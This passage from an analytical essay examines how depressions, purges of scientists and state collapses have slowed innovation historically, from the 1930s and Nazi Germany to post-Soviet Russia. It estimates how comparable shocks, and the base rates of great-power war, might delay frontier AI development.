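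Field's claim that the 1930s were the century's best decade for productivity growth is also disputed. In Kendrick's data, productivity grew only 0.29 percentage points a year faster than in the 1920s, or about 3.5% over twelve years. Robert Gordon once agreed that productivity grew fastest between 1928 and 1950. He later moved the peak to 1950–64, mainly by assuming that businesses kept old buildings and machines in use for longer during the Depression and so had more capital than the usual figures show. Field replies that worn-out machines do less work. The 1930s were not a bad decade for productivity in either version.

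### How both can be true

Productivity can grow for years on inventions that already exist. *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) first attributes the period's productivity growth to factories finishing the switch from steam-age shafts and belts to small electric motors. Most of that switch had taken place in the 1920s. The paper also credits public works. The stock of streets and highways grew by more than 4% a year from 1929 to 1941, which made lorries and warehouses more useful.

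Some companies became more efficient because they couldn't afford to expand. Railways had less and less capital after 1931, but mainly by reorganising their work, they raised productivity by 2.91% a year between 1929 and 1941, up from 1.63% in the 1920s. In manufacturing, where most industrial research took place, productivity grew only half as fast as in the 1920s, and the sector's share of total productivity growth fell from 83% to 48%, according to *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field, 2006).

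Company research grew, though. American manufacturers employed 6,274 research staff in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. The 2003 article dates almost the same early increase to 1929–33, but if the first count is from 1927, companies may have hired some of the additional staff before the crash. The growth after 1933 is stronger evidence that company research expanded during the Depression. DuPont's chemists invented nylon in this period and Philo Farnsworth developed television with private backing, but neither invention did much for productivity before the war.

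Patents and productivity therefore measure different stages of technical progress. A fall in patents can lower productivity years later, but it has little effect if the missing inventions were poor ones.

### Who stopped inventing

Most of the missing patents would have come from independent inventors, who worked outside companies and usually funded their work with savings or money from wealthy local people. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) counts patents by filing date in each decade.

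| US patents | 1920s | 1930s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inventors | 227,000 | 133,000 | −41% |
| Companies | 156,000 | 172,000 | +10% |

The shift from independent inventors to companies began before the crash, as research became more complicated and expensive. To find out how much the Depression added, Babina and colleagues compared counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with counties in the same state where none did. Independent patenting followed similar trends in both groups until 1930. It then fell 13% more in the counties with suspended banks, and the gap lasted 70 years.

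Lack of money seems to have mattered more than lack of customers. Patents by independent inventors also fell more where farmland had lost more value, which would have made local investors poorer. But they did not fall more in counties with higher unemployment or weaker shop sales, though the unemployment figures are a weak test because they date from 1937, well after the worst of the slump.

We can't infer from the 13% how much of the national fall came from the financial crisis, because credit also shrank in places where no bank closed. Mitchener and Richardson, in *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, attribute about a third of the fall in bank lending between 1929 and 1932 to surviving banks that cut back when depositors panicked. They attribute less than half as much to bank failures.

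Large companies gained when independent inventors struggled. In the counties with suspended banks, companies that already had several patents increased their patenting by 6.4% relative to similar companies elsewhere, while new companies' patents fell by 3.4%. Young and inexperienced inventors account for much of the increase at large companies and much of the fall among independents. Babina and colleagues suggest that large companies hired people who could no longer afford to invent on their own.

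Bank trouble still hurt some companies with laboratories. *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation during the Great Depression?* (2014), by Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas, compared such companies across counties. Where banks were in more trouble, companies produced fewer patents, and later inventors cited those patents less. The harm was greatest in industries that needed a lot of capital. It made little difference to the national total because many companies with large research programmes were in safer counties or needed less capital.

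### Fewer inventions or worse ones?

Independent inventors in counties with suspended banks filed fewer patents, but the total number of citations their patents received from later patents barely changed relative to other counties. Citations are a rough guide to an invention's importance, so most of the lost inventions were probably minor. Investors with less money may have become choosier, or inventors may have given up on their weaker ideas. The number of most-cited patents also fell somewhat in these counties when not adjusted for population, so some important inventions may have been lost too.

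Cook County is an extreme example because it includes Chicago, which had the highest rate of bank failures of any American city. In the 1930s total patents in the county fell by 29% and independent patents by 47%, yet the decade's patents later received 34% more citations than those of the 1920s. Part of that increase may be due to timing, since the patent office recorded citations more reliably from 1947 and inventors tend to cite recent work. The comparisons between counties don't have this problem.

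Nanda and Nicholas found that companies produced fewer inventions and less important ones. A company running a large project can't just drop its worst ideas when a loan falls through, because the loan may have been paying for its best one. These companies are a closer match for frontier AI, where a single training run can take up much of a company's computing power for months.

### After 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is a useful check on the evidence from the 1930s because the records are much better. American companies spent about $291 billion on research and development in 2008 and $279 billion in 2010, according to the National Science Foundation. This 4% fall, before adjusting for inflation, was far smaller than the fall in spending on buildings and equipment. Research spending passed its 2008 level in 2011.

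Kilian Huber's *Disentangling the Effects of a Banking Crisis* (2018) found good evidence that a loss of credit can slow innovation. The German bank Commerzbank lost heavily on investments abroad and then cut lending at home, so some healthy German companies lost credit only because they banked there. Companies completely dependent on Commerzbank cut employment by about 5% relative to others. The affected companies and regions also became less innovative and productive, and they had not caught up years after the bank resumed normal lending.

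In *Financial Frictions and the Great Productivity Slowdown* (2020), Romain Duval, Gee Hee Hong and Yannick Timmer compared companies in many rich countries. Productivity growth slowed more at companies that entered the 2008 financial crisis with weak finances, and these companies also cut spending on intangible assets, such as research and software. The researchers estimate that the credit squeeze might explain about a third of the slowdown within companies.

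Researchers' own finances mattered too. Shai Bernstein, Timothy McQuade and Richard Townsend compared inventors at the same company whose houses had lost different amounts of value. Those who lost more produced fewer patents, and the gap was largest for important and exploratory work. Employees worried about their mortgages probably chose safer projects. Unlike the independent inventors of the 1930s, they gave up some of the more valuable projects.

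The lasting losses were large in some countries. Ten years after the crisis, British output per hour was almost 20% below its earlier trend. But the crisis can't have caused all of the losses, since productivity growth in the United States had already slowed around 2005.

Productivity did much better after 1929 than after 2008, even though the 1929 slump was far deeper. One likely reason is that companies in the 1930s still had plenty of recent technology to adopt, including electric motors, lorries and new chemicals. By 2008, many had already made the easiest gains from computers and the internet. AI in 2026 looks more like the technologies of the 1930s, because many businesses have barely started using it. They could keep finding uses for existing models even if developers stopped making better ones.

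### Why research falls when labour is cheap

Companies usually spend less on research in slumps, although in theory a slump is a good time for it. A company with few orders loses little by moving engineers from production to the laboratory, and it can hire people other companies have laid off. Economists have made versions of this argument since Joseph Schumpeter, who thought depressions helped economies adjust.

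In a depression, the main obstacle to invention is a lack of money. Banks lend against buildings and machines, which they can sell if the borrower fails, but a half-finished idea is worth very little to them. Companies therefore pay for most research out of profits, which fall in a slump. In *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested this on French companies. In bad years, research took up a larger share of investment at companies with easy access to credit, but a smaller share at those that struggled to borrow.

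Companies also have a reason to put off research during a depression. An inventor often makes the most money before competitors copy the product, so it makes sense to launch when customers are spending. Gadi Barlevy argues in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007) that this leads companies to do too much of their research in booms.

Cheap labour would help AI developers even less than it would help other companies. OpenAI spent several times as much on computing as on salaries in 2024, by outside estimates. Its best researchers would probably also remain expensive, because rivals that still had money would want to hire them.

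### Where AI's money comes from

The leading cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on AI. They have somewhat more cash than these profits suggest, because accountants subtract depreciation, a yearly charge for equipment the companies have already paid for.

Even so, they have little room for a large fall in income, and much of their income comes from advertising and online shopping, which do badly when people have less money. Suppose a company brings in $100 billion in cash and spends $75 billion of it on AI chips and data centres and $25 billion on everything else, including payments to shareholders. If a depression cut its income to $70 billion and it kept its other spending the same, it would have $45 billion left for AI, 40% less than before. It could avoid some of that cut by borrowing or by stopping share buybacks.

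Other companies have already borrowed heavily for AI. In the year to May 2025, Oracle spent slightly more on capital projects than its operations generated in cash, and it raised $18 billion from bonds that September. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds the next month and arranged another large sum from private lenders for a data centre in Louisiana. Interest on these debts is still due when revenue falls.

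OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors than Google or Microsoft do, which makes them more like the independent inventors. Anthropic's huge share sale in November 2026 should protect it for a while, but a company planning a similar sale after a crash might find few buyers. AI investment rose in the recession of 2020, but that recession was short and borrowing was extremely cheap. (A collapse of investment in AI alone would be a different shock, since the cloud companies' other businesses would still be earning money.)

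### What companies would cut first

In a depression, companies would probably cut capital spending before research, judging by Google's accounts from the last financial crisis. Its capital spending fell by two-thirds, from about $2.4 billion in 2008 to $0.8 billion in 2009, although its revenue still grew. Its research spending rose slightly, from $2.79 billion to $2.84 billion. In 2010, its capital spending rose to $4 billion.

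AI companies would probably follow the same order. They would first cancel data centres that nobody had started building and chips they had not firmly ordered. Builders that depended on new loans would have to stop early, even if their customers still wanted the space. AI companies would then cut marginal products and speculative research. They would protect their leading researchers and most profitable services for as long as they could.

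In a depression, data centre owners would have little reason to switch off chips they had already paid for, as long as the chips earned more than they cost to run. If an owner went bankrupt, creditors would sell the data centre or keep it running. By the late 1930s, bankrupt companies owned nearly a third of American railway mileage, but trains still ran on it.

New compute would therefore fall most. The table repeats the earlier calculation for a war over Taiwan, but with a two-year slump in which companies keep buying some chips. The stock of compute again starts at 100 and would normally triple each year, so companies added about 67 in the year before the crash.

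| Chips bought each year of the slump | Stock after two years | Delay if methods keep improving | Delay if methods depend on new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the year before | 233 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Half as many | 167 | 9 months | 18 months |
| A third as many | 144 | 10 months | 20 months |
| No slump | 900 | | |

The bottom of the range is plausible, since American business investment fell by about two-thirds between 1929 and 1932. But most of the delay occurs even if chip purchases merely stop growing.

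Lower chip prices would partly offset smaller budgets. Nvidia's production costs were about a quarter of its revenue in its 2025 financial year, so if demand collapsed, it could halve its prices and still cover them. Half the budget would then buy the same number of chips. TSMC would also have spare capacity as people bought fewer phones, although AI processors would still need memory and packaging.

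A depression as long as the one in the 1930s would do more damage, because TSMC and the memory makers would postpone new fabs. When demand returned, developers might wait two or three years for more chips. But AI spending is already so large that the stock of chips couldn't triple every year for a decade, so some of the slowdown would have come without a depression.

### Would companies automate faster?

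Companies short of money might buy more AI to replace staff, and some evidence suggests that slumps encourage automation. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn used American job advertisements to show that employers raised their education and experience requirements more in cities that the 2008 recession hit harder, and that the increases lasted. Companies that raised their requirements also invested more, including in computers. They seem to have used the slump to replace routine work with machines and more skilled staff.

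AI may be easier to adopt in a slump than earlier technology was. A factory owner has to buy a robot before it saves any wages, while an insurer can pay for an AI service by the month and stop if it doesn't work. If AI replaced enough office workers, the extra sales could sustain developers' income while other customers cut back.

However, Diego Anzoategui, Diego Comin and colleagues (2019) attribute much of the fall in American productivity after 2008 to companies adopting new technology more slowly. Unemployed people also accept lower pay, which makes replacing workers with machines less attractive, and a company with no customers saves more by closing an office than by automating it. Existing AI could well spread faster in a depression, but AI sales would have to grow enormously to pay for the current pace of building.

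Job losses could also turn people against AI. In the 1930s, some government-approved industry codes under the US National Industrial Recovery Act restricted new machinery, partly because existing factories already had too little work.

### Would governments pay instead?

Governments often spend more on science in a slump, but the increase is usually far too small to replace AI companies' investment. In 2009 the US Congress gave the National Institutes of Health an extra $10.4 billion for medical research and buildings. That was a large sum for biology, but it would pay for less than four days of AI capital spending in 2026.

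Governments have spent much more to rescue industries. The American government committed about $80 billion to carmakers and their lenders in the same crisis. A similar sum could keep OpenAI or Anthropic going for some time, especially if the company rented cheap chips instead of buying new ones. National security would be a strong argument for a rescue, though voters might object to saving an industry they blamed for unemployment.

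China could probably act faster, because the state controls its largest banks. In 2009 the government ordered Chinese banks to lend more, and the value of their new loans rose to about twice that of the year before. Another lending boom like that could pay for data centres and power stations while American investors were cutting back. But money wouldn't solve China's shortage of advanced chips unless Washington let struggling American chip companies sell it more.

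## What happens to science when a state collapses or purges its scientists?

A depression cuts researchers' funding but usually doesn't make them leave. Some governments have driven their scientists out, as Nazi Germany did from 1933, or become unable to pay them, as Russia did after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The damage lasted for decades in both countries. The rest of the world lost less because many of the scientists kept working abroad.

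AI development would be harder to continue elsewhere after an upheaval like this in the United States. Researchers could leave, but about three-quarters of the world's AI compute would remain in the country.

### The dismissals in Germany

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after Hitler took power, his government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most professors. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) cites a count of 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934, or about 15% of Germany's university researchers. Mathematics lost 18.3% of its researchers, physics 13.6% and chemistry 13.1%. Some departments lost nobody, while Göttingen's mathematics department, one of the best in the world, lost more than half its researchers.

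Because the losses were uneven, economists can compare departments that lost people with departments that didn't. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) also compared the effects of the dismissals with those of the bombing of university buildings during the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists initially reduced a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with only 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. Losing a star scientist did the most harm. The bombed departments had recovered by the early 1960s, but the departments that lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after the dismissals.

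Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2011) reports no sign that the scientists who stayed became less productive after losing colleagues in their own departments, even when those colleagues were very strong scientists. Losing a coauthor, however, reduced a physicist's output by about 13% and a chemist's by 16.5%, but only if the two had written together in the previous four years. Many of these pairs lived in different cities and corresponded by post.

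The departments stayed behind mainly because they hired weaker scientists to replace the ones they had lost. The losses also hurt students' careers. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, followed people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. When the quality of a department's professors fell by one standard deviation, its students were 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely to become full professors. Their work also received about 6 fewer citations over their careers, compared with an average of 11.

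Waldinger notes that, according to careful quantitative studies, the dismissals played only a small part in the shift of scientific leadership from Germany to the United States. American universities were already growing quickly, and Germany then lost World War II.

### What the chemists took with them

The Nazis dismissed 93 of the 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, traced where the dismissed chemists went. Twenty-six later worked in the United States and another 26 in Britain. Smaller numbers went to Turkey, Palestine, Latin America and elsewhere. In all, roughly nine in ten found work abroad.

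To measure how émigrés to the United States affected American invention, the researchers looked at the 166 patent classes in which German academic chemists had held American patents. These émigrés had patents in 60 of the classes. The table shows how many patents American inventors received, excluding the émigrés' own.

| American patents per class and year | Before 1933 | From 1933 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
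| Classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | 92% |
| Classes with patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | 14% |

The émigrés explain only part of this gap. After controlling for each field's age and how active foreign inventors were in it, Moser and colleagues estimate that the émigrés added 75 patents per class per year, an increase of 31%.

The émigrés might also have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, the researchers looked at the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to think about American prospects. The estimated effect rose to 71%, which fits historical accounts that antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising American jobs. DuPont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish.

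Neither percentage is very precise. When the researchers accounted for each field's trend before 1933, the estimates became less certain and some shrank. The direction of the effect still seems fairly reliable, because fields with more émigré patents also grew more.

Most of the growth came from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established American inventors did not become more productive. The United States gained from Germany's loss, but much of the gain took twenty years or more to arrive. The effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, after the émigrés had trained collaborators who then worked with others.

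### When the money stopped

The Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had 26.6% of the world's scientists and engineers in 1988, slightly more than North America, according to *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011). Nearly all of them depended on one source of money, and Soviet scientists had no other funder to apply to. *Science in the New Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the central government gave the Academy of Sciences its budget in block grants, which the Academy passed down to several hundred institutes.

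Russian spending on research fell by roughly three-quarters in real terms between 1990 and 1995. Laboratories ran short of supplies, and some lost water and telephone service at times. Scientists told Ganguli of salaries as low as $7 a month, and many went unpaid. Between 1991 and 1993, the number of researchers fell by 6.5% at the Academy, 31% in industry and 35.2% at universities. By 2000, Russia had fewer than half as many researchers as in 1990.

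Dezhina and Graham (2002) report that many leading scientists emigrated while thousands of others left science altogether. Russian science lost both groups, but the world lost only those who left science, since they probably stopped doing research while the emigrants continued theirs abroad.

More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). The full study, by Borjas and Doran under the same title, relies on the fact that Soviet mathematics had developed its own specialities during decades of isolation. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. After 1992, American specialists in integral equations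 therefore had many new rivals, while American statisticians had very few.

American mathematicians with many Soviet rivals published less than their earlier careers would have predicted. They became less likely to write an outstanding paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lesser universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for this loss, so total output in the United States hardly changed. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style fields did worse, and their loss was larger than the gain to the émigrés' students.

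The outcome in mathematics looks very different from the one in chemistry. Moser and colleagues suggest that mathematicians had to compete for journal space and other resources that were fixed in the short run. University posts in mathematics were limited, whereas American chemical companies were expanding and the patent office doesn't limit the number of patents. Newcomers add less when they have to share scarce resources with the people already there.

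Keeping scientists at work in Russia was surprisingly cheap. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any scientist in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compares scientists who just qualified with those who narrowly missed. Ganguli found that the grant had lasting effects. It more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff and made them less likely to leave science, especially outside Moscow, where they had fewer other ways to earn a living. She estimates that over 28,000 scientists received the grant, which puts the total at about $14 million.

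The result applies to scientists near the three-paper cutoff, so it doesn't show whether $500 would have kept a top scientist in Russia. A second grant, for the research teams of top scientists, also raised publications. But it seems to have helped team leaders emigrate later, perhaps because they had kept up the publication record they needed to get a job abroad.

### Why Stalin spared physics

Some governments have kept their scientists in the country and told them what to believe. The best-known example is the Soviet Union, where the agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on changes caused by their surroundings. He promised Stalin better harvests within a few years, while geneticists said that breeding new crops would take much longer. In 1940 the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, and he died in prison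 in 1943. A conference in 1948 made Lysenko's views official. By a common estimate, some 3,000 biologists then lost their jobs. Soviet genetics did not properly recover until after 1964, by which time foreign biologists had worked out the structure of DNA and begun to read the genetic code.

Physics nearly met the same fate. In 1949 Soviet officials were preparing a similar conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois philosophy, but they cancelled it. According to later recollections, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic bomb project, had warned Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project for Stalin, that without these theories there would be no bomb. The story may have been embellished, but the motive is plausible, since the Soviet Union was working towards its first bomb test, which took place that August.

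It also helped that a bomb is easy to test, since everyone knows if it fails to explode. When Lysenko's crops failed, he could blame the weather, careless farmers or sabotage, and local officials had good reason to report harvests that didn't exist. In Nazi Germany, a small group of physicists tried to replace relativity with what they called "German physics", but historians quoted by Waldinger agree that the group never had much influence on physics.

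Before the Second World War, being useful did not reliably protect Soviet scientists and engineers from Stalin's purges. In 1937 and 1938 his police shot Lev Shubnikov, a pioneer of low-temperature physics, and jailed Lev Landau, a future Nobel laureate, for a year. They also shot the director and the chief engineer of the main rocket institute and sent one of its engineers, Sergei Korolev, to a gold mine in Siberia. Korolev later designed aircraft and rocket engines as a prisoner, and in 1957 he led the team that launched the first satellite. After Stalin saw in 1945 that physicists could build an atomic bomb, he treated the ones he needed much better.

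The Soviet government also tried to control whom scientists could talk to. In 1936 *Pravda* accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his best results for foreign journals. According to Borjas and Doran, Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian. For decades the authorities opened their letters and decided who could travel. Soviet mathematics remained excellent, but it had gaps in areas that lacked a strong local school.

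China's Cultural Revolution damaged nearly every field at once. Universities stopped admitting students in 1966, and many professors were soon doing farm work or being beaten in public. Some universities began taking small numbers of students around 1970, chosen for their politics, but the national entrance examination didn't return until December 1977. About 5.7 million people took it, competing for some 270,000 places.

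Even then, the government shielded some military research. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970. The malaria drug artemisinin came from a secret military project that began in 1967 to help North Vietnamese soldiers. The protection was patchy, and in 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, one of the country's leading missile scientists.

Whether other countries gained from these losses depended on whether scientists could leave. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky had left the Soviet Union for New York in 1927 and became one of the most important biologists in the United States. Most of the colleagues he left behind never had the chance to emigrate. Germany's dismissals moved knowledge abroad largely because the Nazis at first let dismissed scientists leave.

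AI in 2026 is in much the same position as Soviet physics after 1945, because governments want it for their armed forces and can see fairly quickly whether it works. A government could still attack parts of it. In the early 1950s Soviet philosophers denounced cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, as a false science, while Soviet engineers kept building computers for the military. Today China requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", but its companies have still produced some of the best published models.

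### How freely AI researchers move

The US and Chinese governments both put pressure on research in 2025 and 2026. Nothing that happened to scientists in either country resembles 1933 or 1991, but the results give some idea of how AI researchers would respond to something worse.

In 2025 the American government cancelled thousands of research grants and proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 57%, though it wanted to keep AI spending at about the same level. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B visa, which skilled foreign workers commonly use. A company that pays an AI researcher millions of dollars can afford the fee, but a university hiring a young scientist often can't.

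The effect on frontier AI has probably been small so far, because companies pay for that work themselves. The fall in new international students is a greater concern. American universities enrolled 17% fewer of them in autumn 2025 than a year before, according to a survey by the Institute of International Education. Someone who would have started a doctorate that year might have joined an AI company around 2031. That would be too late to affect a forecast of AGI by 2030, but it could affect one for 2040.

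More scientists talk about leaving a country than actually leave. In March 2025, three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 scientists who answered a *Nature* poll said they were considering leaving the United States, though people who were angry or worried were more likely to answer. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite years of growing suspicion between the two countries.

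A leading AI researcher who wants to move can find a new job within weeks, whereas the chemists of the 1930s waited years for visas and suitable jobs. In June 2025 Meta announced eleven researchers for its new AI laboratory, mostly hired from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All eleven were immigrants, and seven had earned their first degrees in China. By the end of that year, Yao Shunyu had left OpenAI and become chief AI scientist at Tencent, a Chinese internet company. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist, left to start a company based in Paris.

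China has made it harder for people who work on AI to leave. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some staff at the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, Chinese officials opened a review of the deal. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that officials had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China.

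The Chinese government also interferes with what companies buy. In September 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, it told the country's largest technology companies to stop ordering one of Nvidia's AI chips so that they would buy from Chinese suppliers instead. This probably slowed some projects, but the government was hoping to build up a domestic chip industry, which is very different from purging scientists.

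These controls are much milder than the Soviet ones. Chinese researchers read foreign papers on the day they appear and publish many of their own. They also depend less on foreign training than an earlier generation did. A study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

### What would stay behind

If an American government drove out 15% of the researchers at the leading AI companies, the same share that German universities lost, the companies could return to their former size in less than three months, provided they could still double their staff each year. Germany's experience suggests that a full recovery would take longer, because its universities filled posts with weaker researchers and stayed behind for decades. The losses would probably also hurt the researchers who stayed, because people at an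 AI company work together on the same few models and so are more like coauthors than like professors in the same department.

The people who left would take their knowledge with them, but they would have far fewer chips. Only about 10% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, and a thousand émigrés in London, Toronto and Paris would have to share it with everyone already working there, much as Soviet émigré mathematicians had to share university posts with Americans. The AI researchers might rent American data centres over the internet, but a government that had just driven them out could easily forbid it.

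The bombing study may be misleading for AI. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, explain that universities can replace basic laboratory equipment because it is readily available on the market. AI chips are standard products too, but both the chips and the power to run them are scarce. Losing 10% of a university's buildings in 1944 only inconvenienced its mathematicians, whereas losing access to 90% of the chips would stop most frontier AI projects.

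Still, new chips can be installed in other countries. If every American data centre became unusable and the stock of chips elsewhere kept tripling each year, the world would regain its earlier total in about 15 months. China alone would need about 18 months to match what the United States had lost, and the remaining countries together would need about 22.

A real collapse of the United States would do more damage than this. Nvidia and most of the companies that pay for AI data centres are American, and China could not triple its supply of advanced chips every year without much better access to foreign factories. Rich investors elsewhere might step in, but they would have to do so during a severe financial crisis, since much of the world's savings is in American shares and government bonds. A delay of two to five years seems plausible, with the work ending up mainly in China, Europe and the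 Gulf. This range is only a rough judgement, because no scientific power as dominant as the United States is in AI has ever collapsed.

American AI also has more than one source of money, unlike Soviet science. If the federal government could no longer pay its scientists, Google and Microsoft would still have customers around the world, as long as the electricity stayed on and the courts still enforced contracts. They could also move their headquarters and many staff to another country and leave a few thousand technicians to run the data centres. A purge would be harder to escape, because a government strong enough to expel researchers could also seize the chips.

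The same upheaval in China would delay the frontier much less, because the leading American companies don't depend on China for chips or money. They would lose the ideas that Chinese developers publish, but they might gain many of those developers if they could persuade the American government to let them in.

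## How often do wars, pandemics and depressions of this size happen?

Judging only by the past, there is between a one in ten and a one in three chance that the next ten years will bring a general war among the great powers, a pandemic as severe as that of 1918, a deep American depression or the collapse of a leading scientific power. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about whether the peace between great powers since 1945 reflects a lower risk of war or just luck. These odds matter to forecasters because a collapse of the United States might delay AI by two to five years, and a war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs might delay it by two or three.

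### From one year to twenty

Suppose an event has a chance *p* of happening in any given year. The chance that it doesn't happen that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it doesn't happen for *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one event in *n* years is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% a year, that is about 3% over 3 years, 10% over 10 years and 18% over 20 years.

This formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, so a pandemic that happens once a century on average is no more likely after 100 years without one than after 10.

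### Wars between great powers

The standard record of great-power wars is a list by the political scientist Jack Levy that starts in 1495. Since 1945, great powers have fought each other at most once, in Korea. Steven Pinker and Bear Braumoeller both relied on Levy's list but came to very different conclusions about this period.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker calculated that if great-power wars had continued at their rate from 1495 to 1945, the chance of seeing only one in the next 65 years would have been about one in a thousand. But Braumoeller told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that "nothing has changed." In *Only the Dead* (2019), he argued that seven decades of peace had a 24% chance of happening by luck, and that it would take about 150 years of peace to show that the risk had changed.

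The two estimates seem to cover different kinds of war. Levy lists 64 wars with great powers on both sides, and before 1945 they came about once every seven years. At that rate we would expect nine in 65 years, and the chance of at most one is indeed about one in a thousand. Braumoeller assumed a risk of 2% a year, or two wars a century. That rate fits only general wars, such as the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which drew in most of the great powers. The chance of going 70 years without one is 0.98^70, or 24%, and it falls below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after about 150 years.

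So the evidence that great powers now fight each other less often is much stronger for limited wars than for general ones. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan could be either.

Even for limited wars, Pinker's figure probably exaggerates how much changed in 1945, because great powers had already been fighting each other less often since the 16th and 17th centuries. Between 1816 and 1945 there were only about eight such wars, including the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. At that rate, the chance of at most one such war in 65 years is about 9%. Pinker also calculated the odds from 1815, using other categories of war, and still found them below one in 250.

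In *How likely is World War III?*, Clare (2022) takes a position between the two. If the risk had stayed at 2% a year, the world would have had only a 21% chance of avoiding a major war from 1945 to 2022, so he thinks the peace is at least some evidence that the risk has fallen. He adds that nuclear weapons have made great-power war more destructive and that trade has made peace more profitable.

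A simple calculation shows how much the peace since 1945 should change our estimate of the risk of a general war. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the annual risk was equally likely to stay at 2% or fall to 0.5%. The chance of going 81 years without a general war was 19% at the higher risk and 67% at the lower one. The lower risk is therefore now about 77% likely, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each now is, is about 0.8% a year.

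### Is the long peace luck?

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) looks at all wars between states, not just those between great powers, using a list of 95 wars from 1823 to 2003 with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. It starts from the scientist Lewis Fry Richardson's idea that wars break out at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a fixed pattern. If he was right, neither the rate nor the pattern changed in 1945.

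To test this, Clauset simulated many alternative histories, keeping the years in which the 95 wars began but giving each war a size drawn at random from the actual war sizes. He then compared how often large wars occurred in the simulations and in reality. He counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. In reality, there were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

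A stretch at least that long and that peaceful appeared in 62% of the simulations, even though the underlying risk never changed. A period as violent as 1914 to 1939, which had ten large wars, appeared in 11%. Clauset estimates that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 before anyone could distinguish it from chance. If there were no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has already started one.

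The 62% makes luck look somewhat more likely than it should, because it counts peaceful stretches anywhere in the 181 years and because some of the war sizes in the simulations come from the long peace. If large wars had continued at their pre-1940 rate, the chance of five or fewer in the next 64 years would have been about 6%. But that calculation makes luck look less likely than it should, because it starts just after the most violent period on record.

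A worldwide count could also miss a decline in wars among great powers. Clauset notes that more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset the peace among European powers. Smaller conflicts, at least, seem to have become more common. *The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf, 2012) reports that conflicts between pairs of states have increased steadily over the last century, and attributes this to the creation of new states and a greater capacity to fight.

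Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century, or roughly 0.6% a year, of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million. But battle deaths are a poor measure of how much a war would affect AI. A blockade of Taiwan could shut down its chip factories with almost no deaths, and it wouldn't appear in Clauset's data.

### Pandemics

The best long record of pandemics is in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), in which Marani, Katul and colleagues analysed 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and new treatments had ended some of them. For the 182 epidemics with known death tolls, they calculated each one's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population.

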